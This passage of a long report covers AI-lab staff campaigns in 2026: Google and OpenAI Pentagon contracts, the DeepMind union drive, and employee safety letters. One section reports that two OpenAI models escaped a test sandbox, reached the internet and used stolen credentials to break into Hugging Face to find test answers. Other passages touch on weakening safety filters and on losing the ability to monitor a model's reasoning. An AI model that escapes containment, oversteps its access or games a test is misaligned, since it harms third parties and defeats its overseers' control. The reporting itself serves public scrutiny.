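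The second step is also open to challenge. OpenAI says it runs its own safety software in its classified deployment and has security-cleared engineers "in the loop". If so, a company can see at least some of what happens on a classified network. But cleared engineers cannot tell the rest of the staff what they have seen. The privacy reviewers on Google's Dragonfly project risked dismissal for talking, while an engineer who described a classified operation would risk prison.

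### The contracts

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February and added to it on 2 March. Google signed its deal on the day its staff sent their letter and has published none of the contract. Most public information about the deal comes from a report by *The Information*, a technology news site. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarizes that report.

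| | OpenAI, as published | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | The system "shall not be intentionally used" for it, even with purchased data | The system "should not be used" for mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No directing them where law or policy requires human control | The system "should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight and control |
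| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps full control | Google helps adjust them at the government's request |
| Supplier's power | Can end the contract if the government breaks it | No right to veto lawful operational decisions |

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, and a party that ignores it is in breach. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that Google's phrase, "is not intended for, and should not be used for", carries no legal weight. It records that both sides would consider such a use unwelcome.

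If an agency used AI to list everyone at a protest, OpenAI's amended wording would let OpenAI end the contract, provided it found out and could show that the surveillance was deliberate. Google could not claim a breach of its contract. If a filter in Gemini blocked the request, Google would have to remove the filter, according to Bullock's reading.

The phrase "without appropriate human oversight" is also ambiguous. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that it does not necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and ordering fire. Someone who approves a list of target types in the morning might count as overseeing whatever the system does that afternoon. The phrase may apply to more than weapons, since on one grammatical reading, mass surveillance is acceptable as long as a human oversees it.

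OpenAI's contract also has gaps. Its weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons outright. OpenAI replies that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is reasonable for drones that lose their connection, but a model in a data center could still choose targets and send the coordinates to a simpler weapon. OpenAI also says that the contract locks in laws and policies as they stand today, but the published text gives a date only for the directive, not for the law and policy mentioned in the weapons clause. Bullock noted that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and that other parts might undermine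 its assurances.

The original surveillance wording was weaker still, ruling out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. After staff protests and a customer boycott, OpenAI added the explicit ban, which covers purchased data, and a statement that the National Security Agency and similar agencies would need a separate agreement. Altman publicly called the original deal "sloppy and opportunistic". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal on 7 March, after the change. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) quotes her complaint that these were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

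OpenAI partly met the demand in "We Will Not Be Divided". It accepted the "all lawful" terms that the letter opposed, but with a fairly firm clause on surveillance and a loose one on weapons. Google refused the April demand within a day. According to the organizers, Google had proposed wording that would prevent both uses, but it did not get that wording.

Google and OpenAI both said they were helping to defend the country. OpenAI also wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies, and asked the government to offer all of them the same terms. A Google spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* said the company was proud to join "a broad consortium" of suppliers, and repeated that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon's AI chief,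 Cameron Stanley, said it signed another supplier because relying too heavily on one vendor is "never a good thing".

The Pentagon has a stronger case than its treatment of Anthropic suggests. A military that plans an operation around a model cannot have the supplier switch it off midway over a disputed clause, and voters cannot remove a software company as they can a government. Amodei accepted much of this and disclaimed any role in operational decisions. His two exceptions were limits agreed in advance. A customer is free to reject such limits and buy elsewhere, but that does not justify punishing the supplier for offering them.

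Google never clearly told its staff about the deal. A DeepMind researcher told the *Fortune* reporter Nolan that many colleagues did not know about it, and that the closest thing to an announcement was a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not mention the agreement. Turner learned of the signing from a group chat at 11:45 that night. Only people who know that a contract exists can easily check the April letter's condition, and here they knew because someone had talked to the press.

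### What officials remembered

On 18 March *The New York Times* reported that the Maven protest had left some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google. Some Trump administration officials worried that the company could back out again even if it agreed to broad use of its AI.

On 9 March more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, backed Anthropic in an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders give a court their view of a case. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would harm the whole American AI industry. Turner, who recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind signers and says he introduced Dean to the brief, believes it made the Pentagon hesitate. The *Times* account partly supports him, though its sources also cited as a reason the older protest, which Turner had nothing to do with.

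The employees had therefore affected the customer without threatening their employer. A customer that expects a supplier's staff to revolt may well choose another supplier. But that expectation probably also weakened Google's position in negotiating limits, because a company trying to show that it will not withdraw a second time cannot easily insist on a veto. No source confirms that this is why Google accepted such weak wording, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is enough to explain it.

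According to a Bloomberg report described by The Next Web, Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Its reviewers could apparently still stop a project whose purpose was obvious. An "any lawful use" contract gives them much less to review, because the customer decides the purposes later and in secret.

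### Turner's plan

Turner has published a long account of the campaign inside Google. It gives the view of one participant on the losing side, and the executives he criticizes have not given theirs in similar detail.

He began his campaign in January 2026, after federal immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He decided against another mass petition because Google had already ignored a large one on this subject, and he doubted it would care if 100 research engineers quit. He thought it might care about losing a few star employees, and he came to think Dean alone would be enough. He even thought one person would be stronger than a group, because Pichai could break up a coalition by offering some members large bonuses to stay, leaving the others unsure whom to trust. Still, he says several senior employees signaled they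 would back Dean if Dean took a stand.

Turner expected Pichai to answer a threat from Dean with vague promises, so he wrote 25 pages of specific terms for Dean to ask for. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on the draft. It combined limits on use with a process condition:

- The contract language would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defense.
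- A seven-member Review Body, which the chief scientist would appoint, would advise on contracts. Google Cloud would hold two seats, and members would stand aside only from their own deals.
- The body could delay a deal by at most ten days.
- Management could overrule it, but each time it did so would appear in a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees.
- To abolish the body, management would have to give notice and disclose any findings of non-compliance still outstanding.

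The ethics board that Microsoft's HoloLens signers requested in 2019 would have had outside members with the power to enforce a policy. Turner's advisory body would have had only one sanction, embarrassment in front of colleagues, which made it easier for management to accept. It would also have fixed a weakness in Google's arrangements, because in April most employees had no official way of learning that the company had signed a contract or whether anyone had objected to it.

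The Review Body could read a contract before Google signed it, but like everyone else, it would have had trouble finding out what happened on a classified network afterwards. Turner's draft called for audits that respected secrecy, but the Pentagon would have had to permit them. He concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, and says that Google could then have walked away. The framework also depended on one person, the chief scientist, being trustworthy for long enough to appoint the members, and Dean was gone by August. Hassabis then became chief scientist of Alphabet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Hassabis had co-written the post that accompanied the removal of the weapons ban.

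Nobody tested the framework. Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the document to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. They referred him to their direct reports, who said an answer would take months, and Google signed before he received one.

Turner thinks a threat by Dean to leave would have produced binding limits, and the contract has none, so he infers that Dean never made one. This is a guess about a private conversation. Dean may have pushed hard and lost, and after what had happened to Anthropic, Pichai might have preferred losing his chief scientist to losing the government's goodwill. Turner also says senior managers kept assuring him Google would not sign. If so, that is harder to explain away, because they were wrong and he had written them a memo explaining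 why.

After the signing, Turner wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it, and called the terms "shameful". He then resigned with no other job, having turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, who said management had "lost its moral compass". By August, multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Other DeepMind staff stayed, and some in London tried to organize a union.

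### The 2018 weapons pledge

Turner had a particular reason to think Dean might resign. Dean had signed a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. The institute released the pledge in July 2018, a few weeks after Google published its AI Principles. Signers agreed that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, and promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Hassabis and his fellow DeepMind founder Shane Legg also signed, as did DeepMind as an organization.

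The text does not specify what would trigger action, who judges compliance, or what a signer must do if an employer violates its terms. Unlike the 2016 "Never Again" pledge, which specified when signers should resign, it leaves each signer to work out whether staying in a job counts as support.

Turner argues that senior Google employees who signed and stay at the company are supporting the development of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wants such weapons, and its 2027 budget request included $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Google has agreed to supply the Pentagon with Gemini and has given up the right to veto lawful uses. The signers who stay know this and continue to improve Gemini. Turner holds that they cannot excuse themselves by saying they don't know what the military does with the model, because Google agreed to supply it without knowing.

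One reply is that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it. A company that sells trucks to an army without restricting where they go has not supported every trip they make. Gemini is a general-purpose product, the contract says it is not intended for autonomous weapons without human oversight, and nobody has shown that the military has used it in one. The DeepMind researcher who criticized the deal to Nolan said that models like Gemini are currently too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. He worried about the precedent for more capable systems.

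This reply works for most of what Google agreed to, but not for the filters. Google reportedly agreed to help adjust the safeguards in its own model if the government asks. If Gemini refused to choose targets without a human decision, the Pentagon could ask Google to remove that refusal for a system that fires by itself. An engineer who did so would be helping to develop an autonomous weapon on any ordinary reading of the pledge, and DeepMind as an organization would have broken its word. The head of the laboratory could hardly claim that this was not support. Whether the Pentagon has ever made such a request is not public.

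Staying at Google in April 2026 therefore did not by itself break the pledge, at least on its most natural reading. But it left the signers working under a contract that could require their company to break it, probably without most of them finding out. Turner thinks they had three honest options: explain publicly why staying was consistent with the pledge, say they no longer held to it, or leave. The first seems fair to ask of people who signed in public, and it would have been a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

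Signers might also say that they do more good from the inside. The withdrawal from the drone contest gives this some support, if any of them helped bring it about. Turner answers that the classified contract was the clearest test such people will ever face, and that their presence did not produce a single binding clause.

Dean left Google on 5 August 2026. He and three other senior Google researchers founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning and other sciences. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power, and that Dean said working outside a public company would leave room for decisions not purely in the company's financial interest. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Dean, in his first public appearance after leaving, spoke at Stanford mainly about the focus a small company allows.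 Pichai had reportedly met the four several times to try to keep them.

None of these reasons mentions the Pentagon. The remark about financial interests could refer to the contract, but it fits a research company's need for patience at least as well. Turner welcomed the departure as honoring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information connects the two. If the pledge required Dean to leave, Dean did so more than three months after Google signed the contract.

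## The DeepMind union's deadline, 2026

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that its technology would never serve military or surveillance purposes. By 2024 Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind technology to governments and armies, including Israel's defense ministry, as TIME reported that August. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, asked the laboratory's leaders to:

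1. Investigate allegations that armies and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud.
2. Cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology.
3. Set up a governance body to keep military clients from using it in future.

The signers did not name any army and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", but they linked to a report on Google's contract with the Israeli military. They are not known to have set a deadline or made a threat, so the letter appears to have been a petition.

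Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms. The signers had asked who was using the technology, but most of the answer covered what DeepMind itself would build. Google workers also told TIME that the company sees little of what government customers do, so it may be unable to tell whether they obey the terms.

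Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands. DeepMind's leaders may not have been able to meet them. The leaders had tried to win more independence from Google in 2021 and failed. One employee said of military work, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more".

Several hundred employees signed another petition in 2025, after Google removed its bans on AI for weapons and surveillance. A DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork says that Google ignored the petition and that much of the interest in a union dates from then.

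### What the letter of May 2026 contained

On 5 May 2026, a week after Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) asked management to recognize it and a second union, Unite, as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. Recognition would commit management to bargaining with the unions over the whole group of about 1,000 people tied to the London office, including those who hadn't joined a union. CWU members at DeepMind had backed the request by 98%, but Nolan (2026) points out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the rest of the staff had not voted.

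The letter gave management ten working days to recognize the unions or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated talks. If management did neither, the unions would begin a legal process to compel recognition. The ultimatum was courteously worded. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* quotes the letter's author, CWU official John Chadfield, as hoping that "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary".

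The demands about military work became public separately from the letter. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) attributes the call to end US and Israeli military use to a CWU statement, and Google described the letter as a request for recognition. On the public evidence, Google could have granted everything the letter requested within the ten days and kept all its military contracts.

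The talk of strikes also came from the wider campaign. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind staff around the world were considering protests and "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work likely to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. Nolan, citing the CWU, wrote more definitely that the campaign included such strikes. No research strike is known to have taken place.

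A researcher on such a strike could still come to the office, fix bugs and answer email. Google would struggle to tell the strike from a month of failed experiments, which would make the strike safer to join but also easier for management to ignore. The organizers did not publicly name a trigger, so Google could not know which decision would start or end a strike.

### The four demands

| Demand | Kind of condition | What it leaves open |
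|---|---|---|
| Restore the commitment on weapons and surveillance | Category | How much surveillance it covers |
| End use of Google AI by the US and Israeli militaries | Category, defined by customer | Little, though DeepMind's London managers may be unable to grant it |
| Create an independent ethics oversight body | Process | Who appoints it, and whether it can stop a contract |
| Let individuals refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds | Process, with each employee as judge | What counts as contributing |

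Reports differ on the commitment staff want back. Nolan describes it as a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, which is close to Google's 2018 wording. The summary quoted by AFP is broader, a commitment "not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools". The 2018 wording would probably allow software that helps police follow a suspect under a court warrant, while the summary would probably forbid it. Neither version would end the Pentagon deal, because Google's old principles expressly allowed other military work.

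The demand about the two militaries matters because it names the customers, and the staff apparently want no exceptions. One employee told Computer Weekly that even purely administrative use helps Israel's campaign in Gaza. But Google holds the contracts, and the London managers who would negotiate with a union probably can't cancel them.

The ethics body resembles the one in the 2024 letter and the outside board that Microsoft's HoloLens signers requested in 2019. One DeepMind researcher suggested a more powerful role for employees, telling Nolan that a union might win a seat in the ethics review, in deployment decisions, "or even on the Alphabet board". Google had refused a request for a board seat in 2018.

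The right to refuse work is the most modest demand, since Google could grant it without giving up a customer. Like the transfers Microsoft offered uneasy staff in 2018, it does little for people who work on a general-purpose product such as Gemini. The employee writing for ZNetwork concedes that modern models generalize beyond what engineers trained them to do, so people can build military AI without meaning to.

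*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) says that by December the organizers wanted to be able to withdraw from work on technology that "may enable" governments to kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. A broad reading would cover Gemini itself, so an employee could refuse nearly any task on it. Google would presumably insist on a narrower reading, and then somebody would have to decide each case.

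### How recognition works in Britain

The procedure below comes from the guide *Statutory Recognition*, which covers England, Scotland and Wales and applies to applications received from 30 October 2026.

1. The union sends the employer a written request. The employer has ten working days to respond.
2. If the employer declines but is willing to negotiate, the two sides have 20 more working days, or longer if they agree. The employer may propose bringing in ACAS, the public conciliation service.
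3. If that fails, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal. A panel of three hears the case: a chair, someone with experience of representing employers, and someone with experience of representing workers. It checks, among other things, that at least 10% of the proposed group belong to the union.
4. The two sides try to agree on the "bargaining unit", the group of workers the union would represent. If they cannot, the panel decides.
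5. If most of the unit are union members, the panel normally declares the union recognized without a vote. Otherwise it orders a secret ballot, which the union wins with a majority of those voting.
6. The two sides agree on a procedure for bargaining. If they cannot, the CAC imposes one that the courts can enforce.

The ten days in the DeepMind letter were therefore the statutory deadline. Management replied on 19 May, the tenth working day after the unions made their request public. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that management rejected voluntary recognition but offered to continue discussions through ACAS. The union welcomed the offer, but it had little choice, because a union that rejects such a proposal, or fails to answer it within ten working days, cannot take its request to the CAC.

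Without an extension, the period for talks would have ended in mid-June, but the unions did not apply to the CAC until 12 November. The reason for the delay is not public, though the talks may have continued. The delay helped the unions somewhat. For example, a union that complains of an unfair practice no longer has to show that the practice affected anyone's vote.

The voting rules also changed in April. A union previously needed a majority of votes and the support of 40% of the whole bargaining unit, but the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that a simple majority of votes is now enough. Steinhorn puts the DeepMind unit at 1,200 people, and the organizers hope that more than half will vote. If 601 people vote, 301 can now win recognition for everyone, while the old rule would have required 480.

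The ballot had not begun by 1 December, though Steinhorn expected it soon. The organizers are preparing for one, which suggests they have not yet signed up most of the office. If each stage takes its full standard time, voting could continue into February 2027.

The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) records that most applications pass the initial checks, but a dispute over the bargaining unit can still delay a vote. The CWU branch that organizes DeepMind staff also represents UK employees of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the two sides at Wikimedia could not agree about managers. The committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November, before any ballot.

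A rival union could also complicate recognition. Google is letting Prospect recruit at its UK offices under a new workplace access law (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). If two unions that each have enough members apply separately for overlapping groups of workers, the CAC must reject both applications. Nothing suggests that Prospect plans to apply.

### A deadline and a judge

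Management could put off answering most of the letters to Google and Microsoft indefinitely. If Google had not answered the DeepMind union, it would have lost control of the timetable, because a union can go to the CAC whether the employer refuses or simply doesn't reply. Google also has no say in who judges the result. A CAC panel does that, using membership lists and a ballot that an independent body conducts. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, Sam Altman in effect decided whether the signers' conditions for his own return had been met well enough.

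The procedure also eases the old problem of whether to publish names. A CAC official compares the union's list of members with the employer's list of staff and reports only the totals. The employer learns how much support the union has without learning who its members are.

Once the CAC accepts an application, neither side may dismiss, threaten or bribe workers to influence the outcome. If an employer dismisses a union official for that purpose, the panel can declare the union recognized without a ballot. The American employees whom Google and Microsoft fired after protests had no comparable protection for their campaigns against military customers.

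Using this route is also a risk for the unions. If they lose the ballot, they cannot apply again for the same group of workers for three years. They cannot call off the ballot late if support seems to be slipping, because their right to withdraw ends shortly after the CAC announces that it will hold one.

### What Google would have to discuss

A union that wins recognition through the CAC gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. It can bargain over other subjects only if both sides agree to add them. None of the four demands concerns pay, hours or holidays.

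The company has kept to this list. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes its spokesperson declining a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind now argues they cannot negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. But the employee writing for ZNetwork expected the branch to negotiate over how Google uses their work, its recent military contracts, and protection against layoffs caused by automation.

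DeepMind is right about what the law can force it to discuss. The CAC cannot put the Pentagon contract on the agenda. A court could hold the company in contempt for ignoring an order to follow the bargaining procedure, but even on pay, an employer has to negotiate without having to agree. But if the company means that the law prevents it from discussing ethics with a union, it is wrong, because it is free to add the right to refuse work to the agenda.

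Recognition would bring some other rights. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that an employer must consult a recognized union about collective redundancies and, if the union asks, about safety and training. The union would therefore be consulted about layoffs caused by automation, but consultation would not guarantee that they were prevented. The employer must also disclose information for collective bargaining, and the CAC can order it to do so. That duty would probably not require DeepMind to show the union a classified contract unless such contracts became a subject of bargaining.

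The legal procedure provides a deadline and a judge for the demand to recognize the unions, but not for the demands that led many people to join. On those demands, the staff's leverage still depends on how badly Google wants to keep them. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries a great deal about losing researchers and has not had layoffs in years. These are the organizers' own estimates of their strength, but employees who spoke to Nolan in the spring thought that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their position.

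*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union effort, left in October 2026 over DeepMind's military contracts. Liguori also made public an employment contract that barred researchers from disparaging DeepMind for life. In response, Steinhorn reports, the company is now looking to amend those contracts retroactively, and current employees think the bad publicity has made management more cautious with the union. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

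## Staff demands over AI safety, 2024–2026

The DeepMind organizers object to how governments use AI. Other researchers at the same laboratories worry more about catastrophic risk, meaning that AI systems could escape human control or help someone kill a great many people. They have also written public letters, but have not threatened to strike or resign in any of the main ones. The one mass resignation threat at an AI laboratory, in the OpenAI letter of November 2023, was about who should run the company.

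### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter on the "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signers wanted AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that stop people from criticizing the company over risks.
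2. A verifiably anonymous process for reporting concerns.
3. A culture in which staff can criticize risks openly, including to regulators and the public.
4. No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. Employees who left the company had to promise never to disparage it, and never to mention the promise, or risk losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signers, had refused to make this promise. Zvi noted when the letter appeared that details of these agreements were still coming out.

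The fourth principle contains something like a trigger, since it would let staff go to the press once "other processes have failed." But the signers were asking for permission to go public and did not promise to do so. They also did not say who decides that a process has failed. If an engineer reports a dangerous flaw in March and has heard nothing by June, the engineer may think the process has failed while managers say the review is still in progress.

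OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, after press reports but before the letter. It responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic said in July that it would not enforce its own non-disparagement agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. The Google DeepMind contract that Sofia Liguori made public in October 2026 still included a lifelong ban on disparagement. No company appears to have accepted the fourth principle.

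The signers were mostly warning about things that had not happened yet. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic but observed, reasonably for 2024, that the harms from language models over the previous year had been more funny than terrifying.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked another company. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, broke out of a closed test environment. They found an unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked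 the attack to its own testing.

OpenAI's safety policies define "critical" as the highest level of risk, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls. Several outside safety experts believed the breach may have reached this level, but at the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. In its account of the incident, the company said that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved" and that it had deactivated and encrypted the research system.

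This doesn't answer the experts, because the pledge concerns development and the breach had just shown that a model can do damage before its release. The statement also doesn't mention GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release was no longer upcoming. As with Google's AI Principles, the company that wrote the condition also judges whether it has been met.

Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. So for a while OpenAI did roughly what its pledge required, without saying that the pledge applied.

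### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers warn that once AI automates AI research, progress may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

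The letter has a demand and signatories but no trigger, stated consequence, deadline or judge of compliance. It is an unusual petition because the signers ask nothing of their employers. A threat to resign would have made little sense, because the engineers would have been leaving their employers, not the US government.

The signers want the means to slow down later, but do not ask anyone to slow down now. Those means would presumably include a way for rivals to verify that each of them had slowed. Preparing this in advance is sensible, but it makes the demand hard to check, because a government could "support an effort" with one research grant and a meeting.

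There are good reasons to address a government. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down together, but any that slows down alone loses to the others. Geoff Penington, a signer at OpenAI, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown also raises antitrust issues, so the companies may be unable to arrange one themselves. The US government had also just shown that it could intervene. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

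### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324. A count in Zvi's commentary, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. Meta employees also signed, but Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

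The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, seven weeks before its employees did. Because two of the largest employers wanted the same thing as their staff, the letter is poor evidence of what staff can win from an unwilling employer. Almost a quarter of the first signers still withheld their names, which is surprising given the companies' support.

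OpenAI's endorsement was also cautious. The company wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to control its pace. This statement did not require OpenAI to make any immediate changes.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger of superhuman AI, thought the letter was too soft. The signers open by calling a better future "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or one above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. He also doubted that the letter's "security measures" could contain a machine that keeps improving itself.

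Zvi agreed that the letter's wording was softer than the facts deserved, but defended it as close to the strongest that so many prominent people would sign. The signers' comments support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company will stop by itself and that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary and wanted only a plan for one. Ball would not have signed a letter that demanded a halt, and presumably many more would have refused to sign one that threatened resignation.

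### After the letter

The main events since then, up to early December 2026, are:

- **4 August:** Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the letter in the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026) and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the signers had not requested.
- **Mid-August:** OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).
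- **28 August:** OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.
- **12 September:** Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public the same day, but that Washington and Beijing did not take it up.
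- **Around the end of November:** Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, adds that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally.
- **3 December:** The chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

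The letter does not account for everything on this list. Anthropic's management already wanted a pause mechanism in June, and the breach at Hugging Face alarmed people who may never have read the letter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, links the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to staff concern. But Altman had mentioned OpenAI's pause by the day after the letter came out and attributed it to the breach, so the timing rules out the letter as the cause of that pause. The letter may still have made it easier for rival executives to agree in September, since many of their senior researchers had already signed the same text.

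At most, the accord partly meets the signers' request. External auditors could help verify a slowdown, but the signers had asked for an international effort, and the accord is a non-binding agreement between one government and the laboratories.

### Jacob Coxon leaves

On 7 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on social media after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that "neither company is acting responsibly".

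Coxon left as an individual and is not known to have set a condition that Anthropic could have met to keep him, so his departure cannot count as an ultimatum. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits it with drawing attention to AI safety.

Two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of Coxon's account and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

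People with these beliefs who do not threaten to quit are unlikely to be indifferent. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks but believing that no rival would behave as responsibly. On that view, someone who resigns weakens the most careful company and helps the least careful one. If employees at several laboratories all reason this way, nobody leaves, even though they can't all be right about which company is the most careful.

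### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside research organization OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led a program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The three credit her with coining the term "pacing", which the July letter popularized.

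On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they complain that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, everyone at the company "is left guessing where the line is". They make three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its public promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and should not use the firings as a pretext for giving METR less access.
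2. OpenAI and its competitors should not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor. Researchers currently rely heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and the three say that this is becoming less dependable.
3. OpenAI should reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organizations.

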